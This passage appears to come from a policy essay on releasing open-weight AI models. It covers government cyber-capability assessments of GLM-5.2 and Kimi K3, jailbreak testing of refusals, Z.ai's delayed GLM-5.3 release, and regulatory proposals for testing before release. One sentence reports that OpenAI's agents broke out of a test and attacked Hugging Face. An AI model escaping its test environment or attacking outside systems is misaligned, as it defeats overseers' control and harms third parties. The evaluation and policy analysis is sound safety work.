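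GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 cyber requests with an openly malicious purpose, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused any of ten tasks that involved developing working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. The model apparently responds more to how malicious a request sounds than to what the task involves. This may explain why another evaluation seems to disagree with CAISI's. The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

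Because GLM-5.2 didn't refuse the exploit tasks, removing its refusals would probably do little to raise its score on them. Further training in hacking might do more, though it hardly helped gpt-oss. The assessment has a bigger gap in biology. GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive questions than the American models did, but CAISI scored whether the answers were compliant and detailed, not whether they were correct, so the results can't show how much dangerous biological knowledge someone could get from GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed.

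Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. The British and American institutes released the second assessment, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on July 23, before the weights came out. "The Last Ones" is a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
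|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit development, overall score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Exploits that ran the attacker's own code | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| "The Last Ones", average progress out of 32 steps | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the overall score for the US models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. It completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, although the simulation has no active defenders and includes a deliberate way in. A year earlier, neither gpt-oss nor o3 got through any of OpenAI's simulated networks without hints. The networks are different, but the change suggests that a reassuring result can quickly go out of date.

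The institutes describe no fine-tuning of Kimi K3, and the way it was hosted limited them to a selection of tests. A developer could remove this limit by giving testers the weights a few weeks before release. The Decoder reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) that Moonshot published the weights as planned, and nothing in the institutes' assessment indicates that the release depended on the results.

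### A release that a developer delayed

In August 2026, Z.ai held back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, because of cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At first, only selected security partners could use it, in controlled environments. Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find software vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which measures how well models find known vulnerabilities. That was higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

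None of the 16 technical reports had mentioned this kind of staged release. Z.ai's stated concern was what the model could do, not how long its safeguards would last. A delay gives defenders time to use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers have it. But it doesn't make the weights harder to alter after release, and a company has since begun selling access to an altered version of GLM-5.3.

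### What the rules require

Official rules leave developers a lot of freedom. The European Union published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, describes the code as voluntary. The code advises developers of both open and closed models to adopt core technical safety measures before release. Because developers can hardly monitor an open-weight model after release, the code emphasizes safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warnings to the people who build on the model.

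In the United States, Özcan and colleagues found only voluntary guidance, mainly the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework, and no enforceable rules specifically for open-weight models. President Biden's 2023 order set reporting requirements for developers of advanced models, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. China's rules on generative AI apply to both open and closed models, but mostly concern content, intellectual property and users' rights.

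Özcan and colleagues point out that, without a common standard, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. When Meta released its most advanced open-weight models in 2025, it published no assessment of them against even its own framework, which didn't commit it to publishing one.

Licences don't fill the gap either. Meta's licence prohibited military use, yet people allegedly used its models for Chinese military purposes.

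### Should release depend on a test?

The dispute became more public in July 2026, as the US government considered tighter controls on advanced AI and Chinese open-weight models improved. On July 24, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies published a letter supporting open weights. The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI* summarises their economic case: start-ups, universities and governments that can't afford to train an advanced model can build on an existing one, and competition keeps a few companies from controlling prices and access. A group representing more than 200 start-ups had written to the government with similar concerns on July 22.

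The companies also argue that relying on closed models alone isn't inherently safer, according to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft, Nvidia, Other US Tech Giants Champion Open Weight AI Models* (2026). That same month, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, which used open-weight models in its defence, according to The Decoder. The incident supports making capable open models available to defenders, but it doesn't show that every model is safe to publish.

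OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed the letter when it appeared, according to *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI signed later, according to TechRadar's *Open-weighted AI can 'strengthen safety and cybersecurity' and 'accelerate innovation', Nvidia says*. On August 17, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 by warning that open-weight models with near-leading cyber skills would probably make the threat grow much faster. A company can hold both positions if it thinks the decision to release a model's weights should depend on what that model can do.

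Özcan and colleagues propose a similar system, in which developers would open a model in tiers, and only when they had credible evidence that they could manage its risks. An article in Just Security argues for testing and restricting Chinese models in particular, citing a DeepSeek model that complied with every request for help with hacking and scams in CAISI's tests. It acknowledges that open weights protect users in some ways, since a firm can inspect the model and run it on American hardware. Miller (2026) reports in *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models* that the signatories of the companies' letter object to broad restrictions, but the letter doesn't rule out a narrow testing requirement.

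One objection to any such requirement is that it wouldn't work. In *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI*, a Semafor columnist accepts that users can strip a model's guardrails and that hackers could benefit, but calls enforcing a ban futile and recommends preparing for a world in which powerful models are free to download. A national rule can't stop a foreign developer from publishing weights, but it can affect domestic developers, and Z.ai's delay suggests that some foreign developers will hold a model back voluntarily. The UK AI Security Institute has estimated that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, The Decoder reports. If that gap persists, testing today's closed models gives governments a few months to prepare for open models with similar capabilities.

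Supporters of a requirement also have to choose between requiring that a model's safeguards last and limiting what the model can do once they are stripped. The first rule would currently block nearly every capable model, including harmless ones. The second would block only dangerous models, but regulators would need to agree on the limit and on how hard the tester must try. OpenAI can afford a seven-figure training effort, but many of the smaller developers that the letter's signatories want to help cannot. Government institutes could run the tests for these developers if given the weights early enough.

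Regulators would also have to decide whether to compare a model with a fixed limit or with models that are already available. The second approach seems fair to the developer, since blocking a model achieves little if people can download an equally dangerous one. But if a rule allowed any model that scored up to 3 points above the highest-scoring one available, ten releases in a row could raise the highest score by 30 points without breaking the rule. Wallace and colleagues warn of this problem and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.
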